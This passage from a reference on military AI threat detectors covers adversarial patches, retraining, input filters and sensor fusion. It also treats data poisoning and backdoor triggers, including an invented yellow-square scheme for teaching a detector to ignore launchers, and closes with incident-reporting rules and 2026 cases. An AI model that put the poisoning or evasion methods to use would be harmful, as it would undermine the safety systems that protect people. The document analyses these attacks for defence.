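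The 20-knot drone would probably fail it too. It would take five times as long as a 100-knot drone to reach its target, and a 20-knot headwind would stop it. If designers accept those drawbacks without gaining longer range, a heavier payload or a lower price, the purpose is probably evasion. A drone that can fly faster but slows down only inside radar coverage would be stronger evidence of evasion.

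Whether a new drone is slow by chance or was designed to fly below the detector's speed limit, the defender's first response is to lower the limit, because drones are getting through. If the drone just happens to be slow, the defender accepts more false contacts, collects examples for retraining, and can expect the fix to last until the next new weapon. If designers are following the limit, they can respond to a new setting of 15 knots with a drone that flies at 14. Each further reduction lets in more birds and cars, while the enemy only has to slow its drones again.

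That defender should put money into defences the enemy cannot evade so easily. Microphones or cameras can cover the gap in the radar, and commanders can keep the new limit secret and change it at irregular intervals. Testers should also assume that the enemy will learn about the repair, and try drones designed to get around it. All this costs more than changing a setting, and the money would be wasted if the enemy flies slow drones for other reasons. To find out, the defender can lower the limit and record drone speeds with a second sensor. If the drones still fly at 20 knots months after the radar has begun to detect them, their designers are probably not adapting to the limit.

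## Repairing a fielded detector, and the risks of retraining it

When ordinary software fails, a programmer can usually find the faulty line and correct it. A detector that misses striped trucks can't be fixed this way, because the weakness lies in a huge number of parameters that training adjusted together, rather than in its code. Nobody can point to the ones that make it ignore stripes, and changing some by hand would also change how it scores everything else. Developers can instead retrain the model on better examples, add a filter that looks for the stripes, or check the output against another sensor.

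### Whether anyone can patch a learned weakness

Lohn (2020), in a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that these weaknesses "often cannot be patched the way traditional software can". He compared them to hardware flaws and argued that attackers have the advantage because finding a new attack costs less than retraining a model. CSET and Stanford discussed the problem with security specialists at a workshop in July 2022. In the workshop report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) write that a repair may require expensive retraining, may be impossible, and may make the model worse on ordinary inputs. They expect many organisations to keep flawed models in service and try to limit the damage.

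The RAND study by Zhang and colleagues seems to contradict this. They write that once a defender has spotted an attack, updating the model against that specific example is "often trivial". But this claim covers only the example already spotted, and Lohn, who is also an author of the RAND study, presumably sees no conflict.

The RAND team tried such a repair on simulated radar images of ten types of military vehicle. They added the echo of a corner reflector, a cheap metal object a foot wide that appears very bright on radar, to the centre of each vehicle. The detector's average precision fell from 57% to 32%, and retraining brought it back to 56%. This is a good result, but only for one reflector in one position. The team expected that a larger reflector, or several together, could hide everything, but did not test it. They also gave no score for the retrained model on vehicles without reflectors,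 so it is unclear whether retraining made the detector worse at finding those.

Ukraine's claim to adapt faster than Russia is believable if it means that Ukrainian developers can retrain a detector against a given paint scheme within days or weeks. Retraining that quickly does not rebut Lohn's argument, which is about the next paint scheme.

### From the first misses to a new version

Armed forces do not usually publish their repair procedures, but most of the steps follow from how detectors learn. A commander first needs a stopgap, such as a lower detection threshold, which also causes more false alarms. Assigning more people helps only if they watch the original video and not just the alarms. If crews would find more threats without the detector, the commander should withdraw it. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the radar and radio contest of the Second World War, in which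 it mattered how fast each side noticed that the enemy had defeated one of its devices, and how fast it withdrew and replaced that device.

A spare model, trained on separate data, could replace one that the enemy has stolen. But dividing the data makes every model weaker, so a spare is worth having only if theft is likely. In RAND's tests on small images, a black-box attack reduced accuracy to 18% for the model trained on all the data and to 10–12% for models trained on a third of the data each.

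The developers meanwhile need examples of what the detector is missing. Its alarms are a poor source, because the missed trucks didn't trigger any. Somebody has to search the original video for those trucks, or paint captured trucks and film them. Labellers then mark each vehicle, and the developers choose which images to retrain on. Using only the new images is quick, but the model may lose some of what it learned before. Mixing in old images takes longer but reduces that risk.

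Before release, testers check that the new version still finds the old threats, and they need to check each type separately. Suppose that 5 of 20 threats are striped trucks and 15 are launchers. An update raises the detection rate for trucks from 40% to 90% but lowers it for launchers from 90% to 80%. The overall rate rises from 77.5% to 82.5%, so a tester who looked only at the overall rate would approve a detector that had become worse at finding launchers. Retraining has caused similar losses. Training on fog made a drone detector worse in clear weather, and training on new images of some vehicle types made Shaya's radar model worse at naming the others.

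Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, sending out software takes hours, and training personnel takes weeks. They give no typical time for noticing the attack, which depends on luck and how often anyone checks. Musser and colleagues warn that a fix may not carry over between locally adjusted copies of a model, so the same update may work on some drones and not others.

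If the retrained detector does worse in the field, the force can roll back to the previous version, provided it kept a copy. Rolling back restores the weakness that the retraining was meant to fix, so the force also has to reinstate the stopgap it used before the update. It needs a record of which images went into each version, or it may put the same bad data into the next update.

### Training on attacked examples

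The most direct repair is to retrain the detector on examples of the attack. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, computed patterns to fool YOLOv5, a common detector, and pasted 50 of them into everyday photographs. They retrained the model on an equal mix of these images and clean ones. Then they computed new patterns against the retrained model, as an enemy who had captured the update could.

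| Pattern in the image | Objects missed before retraining | Objects missed after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 53% | 18% |
| Computed patterns used in training | 62% | 16% |
| Patterns computed against the model under test | 62% | 59% |

Retraining made the old patterns nearly useless, but an attacker who could repeat the computation to make new ones lost only 3 points. Lee and colleagues call this a significant gain in the model's inherent robustness, which overstates the result. The gain against random noise is clearer because it suggests that the model learned to cope with partly covered objects, which would help against improvised boards and sheets.

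Even the 16% may make the retraining look more effective than it was. On a strict version of average precision, the retrained model scored 76% on images with the training patterns and 47% on clean images, although covering part of an object should make it harder to find. The model may have learned to treat the pattern as a sign of an object, or the test may have reused training images. Retraining did little harm on clean images, where the share of reports that were correct fell from 74% to 71% and the detection rate rose by about a percentage point.

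Computing each new pattern took about four and a half hours on one consumer graphics card. Getting the updated model is harder for the enemy, so an update may protect the detector at least until the enemy captures a drone that carries the new model.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, got much better results by recomputing the attack against the current model throughout training. The attack combined small, strong patches with faint noise across the whole image. They tested the detector on people who carried a printed-style patch or wore one of two clothing patterns that covered most of the body. The training had included neither clothing pattern, and the attacker had full access to the retrained model.

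| Training | Average precision, patch | Average precision, clothing pattern A | Average precision, clothing pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| With patches only | 35% | 2% | 1% |
| With patches and faint noise | 73% | 25% | 20% |
| Full method, with patches placed at the model's weak points | 78% | 60% | 56% |

Training on patches alone did not help, even against patches. The faint noise apparently helped because it affected every part of the image without hiding the object. Much larger patches worked less well, perhaps because they hid too much of the object for the model to learn from.

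This is the best evidence that retraining can protect a detector against a kind of pattern it has never seen, and it weakens the most pessimistic reading of Lohn. The protection is incomplete. Without an attack, the same detector scored 92.5% on the images used for the clothing tests, so the patterns still lowered its score by about a third. The gain also varied between designs, and a different detector trained in the same way scored only 17% against pattern A. The physical evidence is four videos in which the detector found people in patterned clothing in most frames. Li and colleagues did not test vehicles seen from above, so a military developer would have to repeat the work with its own targets.

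### Filters that look for the pattern

A filter examines each image before the detector does and blanks out or smooths anything that looks like a computed pattern. Developers can often add one without retraining the detector, so it is an attractive quick repair. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven defences, most of them filters, on photographs of pedestrians with 94 types of pattern. Average precision across eleven detectors was 31% without a defence and 77% with the best filter. Another filter did almost as well but took about 30 seconds per image, which is far too long for a drone in its final dive.

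These averages include weaker results against natural-looking patterns, such as pictures of animals. Against two attacks of this type, six filters changed average precision by between −6 and +13 points. However, attackers who use natural-looking patterns give up some effectiveness. Even without a filter, these patterns left average precision above 70%, while three more conspicuous ones reduced it to between 34% and 44%.

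Filters also struggle with patterns they have not seen. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained classifiers to tell clean images from images carrying one pattern. The best reached about 99% accuracy when tested on the same pattern, but the best average across nine other patterns was 77–80%. The type of classifier that had done best on familiar patterns was among those whose accuracy fell the most. Kumar and Agarwal warn that high accuracy on a familiar pattern can give a "false sense of security".

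The second figure would be unusable in most military settings. Suppose a filter is right 80% of the time on both clean and patterned images, and 20 images in 10,000 carry a pattern. It flags 16 of the 20 patterned images, but also 1,996 clean ones. If it blanks out part of each flagged image, it may hide threats the detector would have found. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar problem when they photographed printed patterns with a phone. One of the best filters in the digital tests did worse than many others because it mistook people for patterns and removed them.

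More varied training helps. Zheng and colleagues retrained three filters on their large collection, leaving out two types of pattern. The strongest filter's average precision on the two omitted types rose from about 51% to 72%. Another filter's rose from 4% to 71% on one of those types, but the third filter's reached only 22% on the same type.

An enemy who knows about the filter can design a pattern to defeat both it and the detector. Li and colleagues gave their attacker this knowledge and tested ten such defences. None kept average precision above 6% against either clothing pattern. Many of the ten were designed for small patches, so the clothing test was harsh, but the results on patches also varied, from 19% to 64%. Zheng and colleagues found that a few filters held up fairly well, mainly those whose size or built-in randomness makes the attacker's calculation difficult. An army that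 relies on a simpler filter should assume that the filter will become less effective once the enemy captures a copy.

### Adding a second or third sensor

Combining sensors can work against a painted pattern that nobody has seen before, because paint hardly changes a truck's radar echo. Lohn expects robustness to come mainly from such redundancy. Zhang and colleagues agree, but they did not test combined sensors.

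The benefit depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose that three sensors each miss 10% of threats and raise false alarms on 1% of harmless objects, independently of one another. An enemy then finds a pattern that makes the camera miss 60%. If an alarm needs two of the three sensors, and *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ are the shares that they miss, then

share missed = *m*₁*m*₂ + *m*₁*m*₃ + *m*₂*m*₃ − 2*m*₁*m*₂*m*₃.

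| Rule | Missed normally | Missed when the camera is fooled | False alarms among 9,980 harmless objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 10% | 60% | about 100 |
| Any one of three sensors | 0.1% | 0.6% | about 296 |
| At least two of three sensors | 2.8% | 11.8% | about 3 |

Requiring two sensors to agree looks excellent in this example, but the invented figures are calculated as if the sensors fail independently. If a truck under a bridge is invisible to all three, no way of combining their results will reveal it, and a tractor that looks like a launcher to a camera may look like one to radar as well. If all three miss the same 5% of threats, at least 5% will be missed under any rule.

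Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a laser scanner, a radar and a camera. Two of the three failed to identify the woman correctly as she crossed the road with her bicycle, so a majority vote among them would have failed too. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds. Each change erased the record of her earlier movement, so the car could not predict that she would cross its path. The RAND team recommends that software keep tracking an object even when its label changes, and Uber later made a similar change to its system.

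Adding sensors may not fix a detector, because decoys that give off heat and radio signals can fool several sensors at once. It would also add expense and weight to thousands of cheap drones, so this repair suits a command post better than a drone such as the Hornet.

### How retraining gives the enemy a way in

Training and most filters depend on examples, and on a battlefield the enemy produces many of those examples by choosing what to paint, where to park and what to leave in view of a drone. Retraining on battlefield examples therefore exposes the detector to poisoning.

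Lohn describes a simple form of poisoning aimed at antivirus software. An attacker first distributes a harmless program that resembles the harmful one, and the antivirus model learns that such programs are safe. An army could, for example, try the same by painting yellow squares on hundreds of farm trucks and letting enemy drones film them. Labellers would mark the trucks as harmless, and retraining might teach the detector that a yellow square is a sign of a harmless vehicle. The army could then paint yellow squares on its launchers. Checking the labels would not expose the trick, because every label is true.

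If developers teach a detector to look for stripes, as Newdick suggested they might, the enemy could cause false alarms by painting stripes on worthless vehicles.

The yellow square would be the trigger for a backdoor, a planted weakness that leaves the model working normally until the trigger appears. Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor because the test images do not contain the trigger. An attacker can also plant a backdoor far from any battlefield, by breaking into a developer's network or altering public data. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* describes the same dilemma for software that advises commanders, where taking in more data makes the software both more useful and more exposed.

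In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested how well such an attack works on detectors of military vehicles. They note that military developers increasingly start from public data sets and ready-made models because building their own can be impossibly slow. The team collected 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They pasted a small coloured square into a share of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They trained two detectors on the altered data set, then added the square to every test image and counted how often it produced the label the attacker wanted. The table shows the attacker's best result at each level of poisoning. F1, the score on clean images, combines precision and the detection rate.

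| Training images poisoned | Attack success, YOLOv3 | Clean score, YOLOv3 | Attack success, YOLOv10 | Clean score, YOLOv10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.2% | – | 94.9% |
| 20% | not tested | not tested | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 28.9% | 80.1% | 39.4% | 79.9% |
| 40% | 52.2% | 71.5% | 49.5% | 69.1% |

The attack succeeded about half the time only when the attacker controlled 40% of the data, and by then the detector performed so poorly on clean images that any competent tester would have noticed. The trigger may not have caused the errors, since the detectors often mistook vehicles for military trucks at a similar or higher rate when the square was absent. They may have learned the errors from the false labels instead. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and doubt that an attacker could find the right settings without a lot of conspicuous trial and error.

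They are more worried about attacks that leave the labels correct. Researchers have made these work on image classifiers with much less poisoned data, and someone may adapt them to detectors. The yellow squares would be an attack of this kind, but the number of farm trucks it would take can't be inferred from the TNO figures.

AutoDetect, the team's defence, screens training images before developers use them. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder learned from ordinary photographs, it rebuilds similar scenes well but makes large errors on an odd coloured square. AutoDetect averages the error over each area of 25 by 25 pixels and flags the image if the highest average is unusually large. On the military images, it gave a poisoned image a more suspicious score than a clean one 94% of the time. The figure for the best rival method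 was 90%, and that method needed far more computing.

AutoDetect works best when the trigger square is about as large as the areas it examines. On everyday photographs, its score fell to 53% for squares 15 pixels wide and to 50%, the level of chance, for squares 10 pixels wide. Liezenga and colleagues question whether squares this small could poison a model, but in their experiment a 10-pixel square gave the attacker the best result against YOLOv10 at 30% poisoning. If the false labels did the damage, that result is weak evidence about small triggers, but it is not a good reason to ignore them.

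The team added all the squares by software and used mostly pictures taken from the ground, so it is unknown whether AutoDetect would detect a square painted on a real truck and filmed from a drone. They did not test whether a detector trained without the flagged images works properly. The method also needs some images known to be clean, though 99 were enough for the military set.

### Speed against checking

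Poisoning is most dangerous in a hurried update. Suppose an enemy has planted doctored images in a new batch, so that they make up 200 of its 500 images. If the developers retrain on that batch alone, 40% of their data is poisoned, as in TNO's worst case. If they add 10,000 trusted older images, the share falls to about 2%. The older images also help the detector keep recognizing old threats, so they are worth the extra computing time. The remaining doctored images could still do harm, since in research cited by Lohn, changing a single training example was sometimes enough.

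Refusing to retrain is also risky. Freezing a model keeps out new poisoned data, as Lohn points out, but it also lets an enemy who has found a pattern that fools the model keep using it.

Checking an update takes time, and the harm from that delay depends on how fast the enemy adapts. In the earlier example, where the enemy changed its pattern every 30 days and the defender took 10 days to respond, three more days of checks would raise average misses from 27% to 32%. Suppose a faulty update makes the detector miss another 30% of all threats for the remaining 20 days. Averaged over the month, that fault would raise the miss rate by 20 percentage points. If the checks always catch the fault, spending three days on them is worthwhile only when more than one update in four has it. A one-day check that is equally reliable is worthwhile when more than one update in twelve has it.

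This favours short checks on the most important threats, followed by release to a few units while slower tests continue. It also understates the danger of a backdoor, because the enemy can leave its trigger unused until the day of a major attack. Neither a short check nor a trial with a few units is likely to find a trigger that nobody has displayed yet.

Developers can reduce that risk by choosing where their new images come from. If they paint stripes on captured trucks and film them from their own drones, they know what is in every picture, and the enemy has had no chance to add anything. These images show only the stripes the developers thought to copy, so they will still need some footage from the front, which they should screen most carefully.

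## What counts as a major security incident

A rushed update can let poisoned images into a detector's training data, and withdrawing the detector leaves crews to search by eye. A force needs a way to decide which failures justify either measure and which can wait for the next routine update.

### Errors, vulnerabilities, near misses and incidents

Suppose a detector gives low scores to trucks with stripes on them. That is a vulnerability from the day the developers finish training, even if no enemy ever learns of it. If the detector misses an army truck that happens to be carrying striped road barriers, the miss is an ordinary error, because nobody meant to cause it. If a crew paints stripes on a truck to escape detection and succeeds, the crew has subverted the detector's function, and the miss is a security incident. An enemy who steals the model also causes a security incident, even if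 the detector has not yet missed anything.

A near miss is an event that would have done serious harm if luck or a late check had not prevented it. It can begin with an error or an attack. For example, if a detector misses a missile launcher and a sentry spots it minutes later, that is a near miss whether fog or enemy camouflage paint hid the launcher.

None of these terms measures severity. An ordinary error can kill more people than a successful attack, and many successful attacks on a detector probably result in nothing worse for the defender than a missed truck or a wasted missile. Whether an incident is "major" is a separate judgement, which officials have so far made mainly about computer networks and civilian products.

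### What official tests would miss

| Official test | What triggers it | What it would miss in a detector |
|---|---|---|
| US federal "major incident" | A breach of a government information system that is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or the public, or that exposes the personal data of at least 100,000 people | Paint, netting and decoys, which breach no system |
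| US "significant cyber incident" | One or more related events on or through a computer network that are likely to do the same kinds of harm | Deception that reaches the detector through its camera, radar or microphone |
| US military cyber incident categories | The type of activity, such as an intrusion, a denial of service or malicious software | How many threats the detector missed as a result |
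| EU "serious incident" | An AI failure that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Every detector with a purely military use, and any near miss |

The White House budget office's guidance to federal agencies defines a major incident, which agencies must report to Congress within seven days. The guidance does not cover national security systems, which include computers built into weapons, so it would not apply to a drone's detector even if an intruder altered the software. Theft of a model could count as a major incident if the detector ran on an ordinary government network. But officials would struggle to show "demonstrable harm" from missed threats if nobody had recorded the misses.

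The term "significant cyber incident" comes from a 2016 presidential directive on how federal agencies should coordinate their response to cyber incidents. The directive lets officials count related incidents as a group, which would suit detectors because trucks painted with stripes to fool them matter only in large numbers. It also allows an exploitable vulnerability to count as a cyber incident. However, its definition requires a computer network to be involved, so it would not cover an enemy who fools a detector with paint alone.

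The military categories come from a manual that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2012. They sort events mainly by what the intruder did. Breaking into a developer's network and doctoring the training images fits the category for intrusions, but poisoning the same detector by painting yellow squares on farm trucks fits none. The manual also has a category called explained anomalies, for suspicious events that turn out to be harmless. An officer who wrongly blames fog for a fall in detections could put the event in that category and close the case.

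The EU's AI Act comes closest to a suitable definition for threat detectors, because its "serious incident" covers malfunctions as well as attacks. However, the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it could cover a drone detector at a civilian airport but not the same model at an air base. Even without the exclusion, the definition requires harm to have happened already, so a stolen model would not count until someone used it to cause harm.

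### The proposed Pentagon reporting programme

No federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents, according to Brown, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the annual defence policy bill, would create one for the Pentagon. As a subcommittee drafted it in May 2026, the section would require prompt reports of "covered AI incidents", meaning events in which an AI system does one of four things:

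- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- materially degrades mission performance or reliability, either in real use or under realistic conditions;
- operates in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

The last kind covers near misses, which the EU definition leaves out. The third kind is the most likely to cover a detector that has begun to miss threats, but it does not specify what to compare performance with. If a detector that used to find 90% of trucks now finds 40%, the mission is going worse than before, but perhaps still better than it would with no detector. A unit that wanted to avoid filing a report could choose the comparison with no detector.

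The draft separately defines a "covered AI vulnerability" as an exploitable weakness or systemic issue that could materially affect performance, compromise the system's integrity, create a safety risk or lead to unintended behaviour, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Read literally, this describes almost every detector in service, since all of them have weaknesses learned in training. The word "materially" is meant to separate the serious weaknesses from the rest, but the draft does not define it. Brown and colleagues call the definitions "incredibly broad" and point out that the draft does not define harm either.

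An official designated by the Secretary of Defense would sort each report by whether it needs a response across the whole department, within one programme or locally. These levels describe who has to act, which is only loosely related to the amount of harm done. A weakness in software that every drone carries might need a department-wide response before it has caused any harm, while a disaster caused by one badly installed sensor might need only a local one. The draft gives no criteria for choosing a level.

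For department-wide and programme-level cases, the official would coordinate whatever seems appropriate, such as retesting or limits on deployment. Department-wide cases would also need a written plan of corrective action. Before operational use continues, the official would have to obtain validation that the measures in the plan "have been implemented", but not evidence that they work. Retraining can fix one weakness and create another, so an official could correctly confirm that every drone had received an update even if it made the drones worse at finding launchers. The draft also has no exception for combat, when grounding a flawed detector may lead to more deaths than using it.

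Section 1501 does not define a major incident or require reports to include whether an enemy caused it. There is a good argument for leaving out the cause, since crews can report a problem the day they notice it, and proving an attack may take weeks. But the annual figures that the Pentagon would send to Congress from 2027 to 2031 could then combine failures caused by fog with failures caused by paint an enemy used to fool the system, and a rise in the total would not show whether an opponent was adapting.

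The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a separate bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, takes almost the opposite approach. Its list of covered incidents starts with the theft of a model's parameters, including credible evidence of an attempt. It also includes poisoned data, compromised suppliers and the discovery of a serious vulnerability, which section 1501 would not class as an incident. A painted truck would be covered only if officials treated the weakness it exposed as such a vulnerability or if the Secretary of Defense added it to the list. The House draft would not cover theft directly, because a stolen model has not malfunctioned, but the weakness that allowed the theft might count as a vulnerability in a "related component". Gillibrand's bill also defines a covered contractor as a supplier of frontier models, the large general-purpose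 systems that the Secretary designates, so a company that makes small detectors for cheap drones might have no duty to report.

The House programme had not become law by 4 December 2026. It was in the version that the committee approved on 4 June by 44 votes to 12 (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The full House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats opposed it over the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version on 14 July for the same reason (CBS News, 2026, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*).

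By December the two chambers were close to a compromise. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that the Senate majority leader filed a procedural motion on 3 December to advance a shell bill that could carry both the defence bill and money to keep the government open. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that negotiators might release the final package within days. Congress has passed a defence policy bill every year for half a century, so some bill will probably become law. Negotiators have not yet published the text, so it is unclear whether it includes the incident programme.

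### A working test for "major"

No official test fits a military detector well, so the one that follows is this reference's own. Its thresholds are judgement calls, and a force could reasonably set them elsewhere. An event is a major security incident if it meets both of these conditions:

- **Enemy control.** An enemy caused the event, or gained from it the means to make the detector fail.
- **Serious harm.** The event has led to deaths, the loss of something the force cannot readily replace, or the failure of a mission, or it has given the enemy the means to cause such harm now.

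It must also meet at least one of these:

- **Reach.** It affects much of the fleet, or much of what the detectors protect.
- **Duration.** It has lasted longer than the normal interval between checks.
- **Slow recovery.** The force cannot restore its protection within a day, even with a stopgap.

While the cause is unknown, the force should assume an enemy is responsible. If investigators rule that out and the other conditions hold, the event is a major failure. It needs an equally fast response, but the repair does not have to anticipate an opponent looking for a way around it.

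Enemy control is the most debatable condition. A drone that the system misses can kill just as many people when the cause is fog, and a commander who fears blame has a reason to call an attack an accident. The National Academies avoid both problems by using a single term for accidents and attacks. The condition is still worth keeping because an enemy can repeat an attack and hold it back until it would do the most damage, which makes the past failure rate a poor guide to the next month. Presuming an enemy was responsible until someone shows otherwise at least puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to downgrade the event.

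The test counts harm that the enemy is now able to cause, so that the force can respond before anyone dies. If all possible harm counted, nearly every vulnerability could be classed as major, and the important reports would get lost among the rest. The test therefore requires the enemy to have the means already, such as a stolen model or a paint scheme that fools the detector. A weakness that only the defender's own testers know about does not qualify, although the force should still fix it. This requirement works less well in practice because a defender often has to guess what the enemy knows.

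Reach matters because copies of a model tend to share its weaknesses. The test lets a force measure reach by what the detectors protect, because counting copies can mislead. For example, losing one radar that protects a port vital to a whole campaign could matter more than losing a thousand cheap drones. Reach may be hard to establish early on, because locally adjusted copies of a model can behave differently.

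Someone could object that reach and duration only count harm a second time. That would be true if anyone could count the harm directly. For misses, nobody usually can, and a rough estimate has to stand in for the count:

extra threats missed = (*M* − *m*) × *N* × *s* × *d*

Here *m* is the normal share of threats missed and *M* the share missed during the incident, as before. *N* is the number of threats the whole fleet faces each day, *s* the share of them that meet an affected detector, and *d* the number of days. Suppose misses rise from 10% to 60% and the fleet faces 1,000 threats a day. This same rise causes 10 extra misses if the failure affects 2% of threats for one day, and 7,000 if it affects all of them for two weeks.

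Duration is also an imperfect measure, because an enemy may need the detectors to fail for only one night. The test therefore requires just one of the last three conditions. Requiring two would shorten the list of major incidents but leave out an attack that fooled every detector during a single raid and stopped working by morning.

Recovery depends on the victim as much as on the attack. The same paint scheme might be a major incident for an army with one sensor and a minor one for an army that can switch to radar. The test is therefore unsuitable for comparing armies, but it still helps a commander decide how urgently a particular force needs help. Commanders tend to be optimistic about repairs, so "within a day" should mean that someone has already restored protection that quickly in an exercise.

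### Hard cases

The table applies the test to invented cases.

| Case | Enemy control | Serious harm | Reach, duration or slow recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missed striped truck | Possible | No | Unknown | Not major |
| A decoy draws one costly missile | Yes | No | No | Security incident |
| Decoys use up a battery's missiles before a deadly raid | Yes | Yes | Reach and slow recovery | Major |
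| An enemy steals the model but has not used it | Yes | Means to cause it | All three | Major, but debatable |
| Weeks of unnoticed misses | Unknown | Probable | Reach and duration | Major until the cause is known |
| A new drone gets through and kills people | Not if built for other reasons | Yes | Usually reach | Major failure |

If a detector misses a truck painted with stripes, that one miss is weak evidence that the paint works, because detectors also miss plain trucks. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 10% chance that stripes raise the miss rate from 10% to 60%, and otherwise expects them to have no effect. After one miss, that chance rises to 40%, and after a second independent miss it rises to 80%. A single miss therefore justifies an hour running the detector on footage of striped trucks, but not an emergency update. If the footage shows that the paint works on the detector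 that every drone carries, the incident becomes major because the enemy has a way to move supplies past the whole fleet.

Firing a million-dollar missile at a foam decoy drone is expensive, but a force that expects decoys has already accepted some losses of this kind. The loss is more serious when missiles are scarce. If a battery has eight missiles and fires six at decoys, it has two left for the armed drones behind them, and retraining the detector the next morning won't replace the missiles. Rosenberg and Rainey mention that in December 2026 Congress was still negotiating money to replace munitions that US forces had used up, which suggests how slow replacement can be.

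The result for the stolen model is the least certain in the table. In outdoor trials, printed patterns ranged from useful to useless even when their designers had the model, so the thief may gain little. One could reasonably call the theft an incident and wait for evidence before calling it major. The argument against waiting is that the thief can also test cheaper disguises in private, and the first evidence might be a successful attack. The defender cannot take the copy back, only replace the model, and the replacement may share many of the same weaknesses.

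A dirty lens, a faulty software update or a new enemy paint scheme can each cause a detector to miss more targets for weeks. If an update caused the misses, this is a major failure, and restoring the earlier version may end it. If the enemy caused them, the force also has to find out what got past the detector during those weeks and whether it left anything behind, such as hidden ammunition.

A fibre-optic drone that radio detectors miss would count as a major failure if it killed people, but not as a major security incident, because its designers were responding to jamming and not to the detector. A drone that slows down only when it comes within radar range would be a major security incident. In the first days the defender may not know which kind of drone it faces, so the presumption of an enemy attack applies, although it will sometimes be wrong and waste money.

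### The Chinese ship and the Minab school

Two reported events from 2026 show where the boundaries lie. Neither involved a known attack on an AI system.

CNN reported in September that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, a military analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard report. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

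Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that the chatbot had combined public information with secret intercepted signals, and that neither the Pentagon nor the command concerned had commented officially. If CNN's sources are right, this was a near miss that would fit the fourth kind of incident in section 1501, because boarding the ship could foreseeably have caused serious harm. It was not a security incident, since nobody has alleged that an enemy fed the chatbot false data. The chatbot was also not a detector in the sense used here, because it was interpreting intelligence about a cargo list rather than searching sensor data for threats.

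The case is still relevant to detectors because commanders trusted a chatbot's guess once it appeared in a report that looked like any other. People who receive coordinates from a detector may trust them in a similar way if they never see the yellow box on the satellite image or its score. A late check caught the error this time, but the sources told CNN that similar errors had happened before and that the US military has no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets.

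In the second event, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Bloomberg later described the findings of an internal Pentagon investigation, citing officials familiar with it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* explains that the site had once been part of a military compound and that the main targeting database still listed it as one. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database.

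AI's part in the strike is disputed. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that officials told Bloomberg some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to spot outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes the system, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school on its own. The published accounts also do not describe a detector that misidentified the school in an image.

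Under the working test, the Minab strike far exceeds the threshold for serious harm but does not meet the condition for enemy control. If AI contributed to the strike, it was part of a major failure. Otherwise, intelligence and human checking failed, and an AI system was present but did not contribute. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and how the incident is categorized has no bearing on that question.

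Section 1501 might not capture what went wrong in the Minab strike, because it defines an incident by what an AI system does, such as causing harm or operating outside its limits. In that strike, according to officials, people trusted software to perform a check that it did not perform. Palantir could argue that its system had done nothing wrong, and the Pentagon could then leave the strike out of its count of AI incidents. A reporting programme that also recorded what the operators had expected the software to do would catch such failures.

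### Why misses leave so little trace

Both events came to light because forces acted, or nearly acted, on a false identification. Missed threats are harder to discover because the system logs nothing when it fails to detect a truck, while a false alarm leaves a log entry, an analyst who looked at it, and sometimes a ruined building.

A detector can start missing many more threats with little change in its own records. In the earlier example of an area with 10,000 objects, a normal day brought 118 alarms, 18 of them real. If a new paint scheme raises the miss rate from 10% to 60%, the detector reports 8 real threats and still raises about 100 false alarms, so the total falls to about 108. The number of false alarms can easily vary by 10 from day to day by chance, so someone watching only the total would probably not notice that the detector had lost more than half of its real detections.

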